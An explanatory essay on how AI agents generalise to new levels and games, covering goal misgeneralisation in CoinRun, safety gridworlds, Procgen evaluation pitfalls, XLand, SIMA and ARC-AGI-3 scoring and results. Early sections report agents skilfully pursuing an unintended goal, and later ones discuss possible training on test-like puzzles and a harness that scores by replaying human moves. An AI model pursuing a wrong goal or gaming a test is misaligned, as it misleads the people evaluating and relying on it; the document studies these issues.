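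Another objection is that the test was unfair. Every training level rewarded running right as much as getting the coin, so the agent had no way to learn which one the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and say that such failures are unavoidable unless the network happens to be biased towards the intended goal. Their result is evidence of what can happen with a correct reward and a large but one-sided set of levels, but not that agents pursue wrong goals when they have evidence for the right one.

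In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of a level could find coins anywhere in it. Agents in the maze needed more variation. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner, they kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

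Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the problem without showing the agent any rewards in the new levels. Their program explored 50 levels with moved coins and produced two guesses about the true reward, which were in effect reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. After a person picked the coin, the agent practised in the new levels using that guess as its reward, and then got 71.7% of coins. An agent that pursued the average of both guesses, without a person's choice, got 65.4%. Neither result is zero-shot, and both are hard for others to check because the method belongs to the researchers' company, Aligned AI, and is not public.

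*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more general remedy, which is to concentrate training on levels where the agent has high regret. Regret is the best reward possible in a level minus the reward the agent gets there. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 10,000, and an agent that only runs right always misses it there. The agent still averages 99.99% of the maximum reward, so ordinary training would do little to change its behavior. But its regret in that one level is the full value of the coin, so regret-based training would select such levels again and again.

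The study proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training nearly maximises average reward, but not when it nearly minimises worst-case regret. In grid games, agents trained on randomly chosen levels misgeneralised. Existing regret-based methods were more resistant, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods still need a generator that can produce levels that expose the problem, so they would not have helped with the original CoinRun, where the coin is always in the same place.

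### The earlier concern with changed conditions

Before CoinRun existed, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small grid games for eight safety problems, including how an agent can behave reliably when its test environment differs from its training environment. In the game for that problem, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the safe crossing shifts by one square in the test.

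Leike and colleagues gave every game two scores, a reward the agent receives and a hidden "performance function" that measures what the designers want. If the two differ, the game poses a specification problem, because the designers have rewarded the wrong thing. If they are the same, as in the lava game, it poses a robustness problem. A2C and Rainbow learned to collect the visible reward quite well but struggled to reach the maximum score in the robustness games.

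The altered CoinRun is also a robustness problem in this sense, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Langosco and colleagues' contribution was to distinguish incompetence from skilful pursuit of the wrong goal. They argue that the latter may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

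An average score may hide serious accidents. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses lava grids where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching lava and 0 for running out of time. An agent that reaches the goal in 80% of new grids and dies in the other 20% averages 0.6, the same as one that reaches the goal in 60% and safely runs out of time in the rest. The study therefore counts solved grids and deaths separately.

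In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the same gridworlds in text form. The models received the grid and a list of possible moves, but no description of the aim or the rewards. They came close to the maximum in most of the robustness games. The shifted lava crossing was the hardest.

| Model | Average reward, shifted lava crossing (maximum about 40) |
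|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 |

These failures differ from the one in CoinRun. GPT-5-mini understood that it had to avoid the lava but misjudged positions in the text grid. It sometimes went around the lava and reached the goal, and at other times wrongly concluded that it was in line with the gap and walked into the lava. The models had also not practised on the original crossing, so their scores measure how well they handle an unfamiliar layout, not how well they adapt to a change. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026.

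### What has improved by 2026

The clearest improvement is in how researchers test agents. Studies that use Procgen now routinely report results on held-out levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports them for agents that learn inside a world model, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports them for a method descended from DQN. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 and found that 11 tested agents on held-out levels.

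Training on generated levels has also become an established technique. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes it as effective for producing agents that can handle levels ranging from simple grids to three-dimensional worlds. Keshari cites 2023 work that improved results on new Procgen levels by letting agents explore during the test.

A held-out score can still be misleading. Keshari trained PPO agents on eight Procgen games and compared them with random play on the same levels. A tester can either sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely action. The table shows how much this choice matters on held-out levels.

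| Game | Random play | Actions drawn by probability | Most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same trained network scored five times as much as random play or only half as much, depending on whether the tester had it choose actions with some randomness or always take the most likely one. Without randomness, an agent may repeat a failing move forever, although Keshari didn't establish that this caused the low score. Nine of the 11 projects that used held-out levels had no explicit setting for this choice in their test code.

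A coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, so the score for random play means that an agent pressing random buttons reached the coin in about a third of levels. That makes the 67% success rate of agents trained on 100 levels in 2018 less impressive, though the two versions of the game may differ in difficulty.

Most of these agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount for Procgen's easy setting, so their scores don't show the best that agents could do in 2026. Keshari trained some agents for 25 million steps. In Heist, where the player collects keys to open locks, the longer training raised the average score on training levels to 6.94, about twice that of random play, but the score on new levels did not improve.

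## Does training on very many environments produce agents that cope with new games?

Agents trained on very many environments can cope with some new games, and the strongest language models of late 2026 learn certain new puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person. It is less clear how far this skill extends beyond games like those they trained on. In CoinRun and Procgen, agents trained on thousands of levels often handled new levels of the same game easily. Researchers then began to vary the game itself, hoping agents would learn how to approach games in general.

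### XLand

DeepMind tried this with XLand, a simulated 3D world introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each task combines a generated landscape, a game and sometimes other players. The game gives every player a goal made of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow pyramid. Combining these conditions produces a vast number of games, some cooperative and some competitive.

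Many random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the training program kept only those that suited the current agent's ability. DeepMind also trained its agents in generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, then outperformed it. Agents in the fifth and final generation had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

An agent could have a good average score and still fail completely on some tasks, so the team compared agents by percentiles. If an agent's 10th-percentile score is 0.3, for example, it scores at least 0.3 on 90% of the tasks. On the held-out tasks, which included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, the final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of tasks, which people couldn't do either.

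This was zero-shot play in games the agents had never practised, which none of the Atari results had shown. But avoiding complete failure is an easy standard to meet. The held-out games also had the same physics and kinds of object as the training games, and the agent received its goal as input, so it didn't have to work out what the goal was.

### Learning a new task in a few tries

DeepMind's next agent, AdA ("adaptive agent"), had to work out more for itself. In its version of XLand, objects could change into other objects when they touched, according to rules the agent often couldn't see. AdA played each task several times in a row and remembered earlier attempts, but its network's weights stayed fixed. It used the same idea as RL², the method with a two-episode memory, but had a much larger memory and far more varied training.

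*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with people on 30 hand-designed, held-out tasks. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as people, especially over the first few attempts. The researchers divided each group's scores by that group's own maximum, so the result shows that AdA adapted about as quickly as people but doesn't show whether it played as well.

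### From generated worlds to commercial games

DeepMind's SIMA agents play commercial 3D games with a keyboard and mouse, using what they see on the screen and instructions in ordinary language, such as "chop down the tree". In 2024 the team trained agents on all but one of a set of games and tested them on the one left out. According to DeepMind, these agents did nearly as well on average as an agent trained only on that game. The comparison shows that skills carried over between games, but both kinds of agent may still have played poorly by human standards.

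Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025), in *SIMA 2*, built the next version of SIMA on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. They tested it in two environments that were not in its game training, a Viking survival game called ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, and it completed more instructions than the first version in both. They also tried it in explorable worlds generated by the model Genie 3. In these tests, the agent mostly had to follow short instructions rather than win a game.

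Gemini also makes it harder to say what was new to the agent. SIMA 2 may never have practised Minecraft, but Gemini's training data almost certainly included some of the many Minecraft guides on the web. DQN began with random weights, so researchers knew exactly what data it had learned from. When an agent built on a language model is described as never trained on a game, that may mean only that nobody deliberately trained it to play that game.

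### How can a game be new to a language model?

One safeguard is to choose a game released after the model's training data ends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after that date. However, the game is a sequel, so the training data could have included a great deal about its predecessor's similar rules. The result was also a single success rather than a measured win rate.

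Researchers can instead write new games and make players discover the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) does this with text games, and compares how models play when they are told the rules and when they are not. A model that does well only when told the rules can carry out a plan but struggles to discover the rules itself.

The most widely reported test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. In ARC-AGI-3 the solver plays games, while the foundation's two earlier tests used static puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to another grid.

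### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games from an in-house studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The models' instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but don't explain what counts as winning or what the buttons do.

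The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on ideas that the foundation regards as basic to human thought, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check that two of their games differed enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

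The designers also required that random moves solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the easy opening levels.

The games fall into three sets:

| Set | Games | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation, and model providers' systems during a test |
| Fully private | 55 | A few trusted partners, for the annual competition |

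The leading companies run their models on their own computers, so testing a model on the semi-private games means sending the games to the company. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to keep the data, but it accepts that some could leak over time. Its other main defence is to release a new version of the test about once a year.

### How the scoring works

A player's score depends on the number of moves as well as on the levels solved. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions, h, among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

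S = min(1.15, h / a)²

and an uncompleted level scores 0. If the median person took 10 actions and the agent took 20, the agent scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it took 100, it scores 1%. The cap of 1.15 limits the benefit from a lucky shortcut.

Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent plays a six-level game, matches the human median on levels 1, 2, 4 and 5, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and never finishes level 6. Its score is

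(1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 + 5 + 0) / 21 = 61%

An agent can't make up for levels it doesn't complete by being very efficient on the others, because its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In this example the limit is 15/21, or about 71%. The final score is the average over all games.

The score counts only actions taken in the game, so an agent can reason for hours or simulate thousands of moves internally without lowering its score. This suits a test of how much experience an agent needs, but it doesn't measure the total effort.

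### What the human baseline means

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game on their first try. It doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

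The baseline is also harder to match than the median of all players, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level, but it is easier than the original baseline, the second-best person on each level. The foundation changed the baseline after finding that one lucky early choice could decide a player's score. It estimates that this change and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. An agent that scores 100% is therefore well above the average person on these games, but not necessarily better than the best players.

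### Under 1% in March 2026

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading language models scored close to zero on the semi-private games: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. To limit costs, the testers stopped an agent on any level where it had used five times as many actions as the median person. This cutoff can't explain the low scores, because an agent that finished a level at that point would earn only 4% for it.

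Simpler programs had done better in a trial competition in 2025, though on only three hidden games. The winner, which scored 12.58%, used a small convolutional network and reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those. The foundation describes it as a search meant to come across a winning combination by chance.

ARC-AGI-3 games may have been harder for language models because the models received the grid as text. *DiG-bench* reports a side experiment with five extra games, not part of the benchmark, that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of characters instead of a grid. People needed fewer steps than the models in the original games, but not in these versions. The copies are inexact because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that the models' low scores came partly from trouble with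 spatial reasoning, not only from trouble discovering rules.

### The software around the model

A language model needs a program, called a harness, to connect it to the game. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the harness controls the model's context and memory, provides tools and organises its planning. A harness can also contain a lot of human knowledge about a game. In an extreme case, the foundation released one that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. This is the same method as the Brute's fixed scripts in Atari, and the score doesn't measure the model's ability.

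Less obvious tailoring can mislead too. The foundation asked researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. Using a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

By the summer of 2026, the harness described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reached about 99% on the public games. It made the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. If it scored below 80 on a game, the system played it again with a different model and kept the higher score, so the figure is a best-case result. Results on the public games are also a poor guide to results on the hidden ones, as one entrant in ARC Prize's 2026 competition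 found, according to the organizers.

### Why one model can score 70% and 100%

The foundation originally used one minimal harness for every official score. After each move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only the reply, which could include notes. When the record of the game grew too long, it cut off the oldest part.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the test discarded its models' reasoning between moves, although they were trained to keep it. In effect, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized earlier text instead of cutting it (a process called compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

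Chollet accepted part of this objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if they are available to all customers and nobody developed them for the test. Harnesses that contain knowledge of the test are still not allowed. The foundation now reports results from two setups. The standard setup keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write, while the "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long games as the model's maker intended.

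Scores rose quickly under both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for that model. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports later results from the foundation's December announcement, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists some of the same scores.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | Not tested |
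| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2's standard score is slightly above the 79% that Zvi Mowshowitz gave in November in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The *Results* page doesn't specify which setup produced its 97.7%, but it was probably the non-standard one, since the foundation uses only two and the standard score is much lower.

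The columns differ mainly in memory. In the standard setup, a model has to decide after each move which of its discoveries to write down, and it loses the rest, so the amount of reasoning it does matters a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on its effort setting, but at least 96.7% with the adapter at every setting.

The standard setup tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter gives the model no information about the games, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the hidden games did not come from a harness tailored to them. Its 70.3% in the standard setup shows that this ability still depends on a suitable memory.

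### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

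DQN, by contrast, needed weeks of play for each Atari game. GPT-6 Astra's weights stay fixed during the test, so in that sense the result is zero-shot. But like AdA, the model learns within a game, by keeping a record of what it has tried. Its notes describe objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In a different setup that let it run programs, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols.

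GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

Smaller systems have also improved. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for an agent built on an open Chinese model. The agent ran for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. It tests guesses about the rules with short sequences of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Frieder's team designed it for games of this type but did not train it on the test games. The competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal.

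### General skill or wider coverage?

The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months may mean that the models became better at working out unfamiliar games in general, or that their training came to cover so many similar puzzles that the hidden games were no longer very unfamiliar.

The private games favour general skill to some extent. Each has its own rules, and the designers tried to make them differ from the 25 public games, so a model that had memorised the public games would still have to find out how a new one works. Some of the early failures came from lost memory, as Sol's jump to 38.3% showed, so the models' underlying skill probably grew more smoothly than their official scores.

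The history of the earlier ARC-AGI tests favours the explanation that models succeed because their training covered similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies, intentionally or not, trained models on so many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that the hidden puzzles became easy. A company can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the correct solutions. As evidence, the foundation points to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning although its prompt gave neither the numbering nor the name of the test.

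The same could happen with small grid games. The foundation published the 25 public games in March, which showed developers what the hidden ones would look like. As far as anyone knows, the hidden games were new to GPT-6.2 Astra, but its makers had eight months to prepare it for that type of game. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the leading companies don't publish their training data.

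Two smaller models scored far higher on the still puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the first and 2.55% on the second, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle evidently didn't carry over to the other, although part of the difference may come from how the harness handled the models' memory.

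These explanations can both be partly right. XLand and AdA were attempts to produce general skill by training agents on a wide range of tasks, and AdA's training gave its agents practice at learning new ones. If companies trained their models on thousands of games with hidden rules, the models may have learned a useful procedure for discovering rules as well as answers to particular games. ARC-AGI-3 can't show how different a new game can be before such a procedure stops working, because all its games use the same kind of grid and, as the foundation acknowledges, have predictable rules and fixed goals.

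### Which tests would separate them?

The foundation watches for one sign of overfitting, the difference between scores on the public and semi-private games. But its documents conflict on which set is harder, so it's unclear what difference to expect without overfitting. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the semi-private games are much harder, while according to the testing policy, the public ones are. Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the paper better. When scores are close to 100%, the difference almost disappears, so it can't be used to distinguish overfitting from a difference in difficulty. And since both sets use the same format, comparing them wouldn't reveal training on that format in general.

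Testing today's models, unchanged, on new games in a different format would be more informative. The games might involve chance, hidden information or time pressure, and should be about as hard for people as the current ones. General skill would be the better explanation if the models did well at first contact, and coverage would be if they again started near zero and improved only after companies had seen the format. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will test the invention of new ideas, so a low score could mean that the task is harder, not that the models can't handle an unfamiliar format.

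Researchers could also change the hidden games in ways that break common patterns, as Blüml and colleagues did with Atari games. The "undo" button might move the player instead, or objects might pass through walls. People would need some extra moves to adjust. A model with general skill should need about as many, while one that relied on familiar patterns should do much worse.

The most direct evidence would come from training two copies of an open model, giving only one of them practice on rule-discovery games, and testing both on games less and less like the ones it practiced. If the practiced copy's advantage shrank quickly as the games became less similar, its skill would be mostly the result of having trained on similar games. Such an experiment is expensive, but DeepMind's XLand work had the main thing it requires, a complete record of what the agents had trained on.

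Tests outside games help show whether skill at new games reflects skill at new tasks of all kinds. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others in November 2026 on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. This is a reason not to treat a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of how well the models would handle an unfamiliar job. It doesn't show that they are poor at learning new games, because real work differs from puzzle games in many ways, including that it often has no clear winning state.
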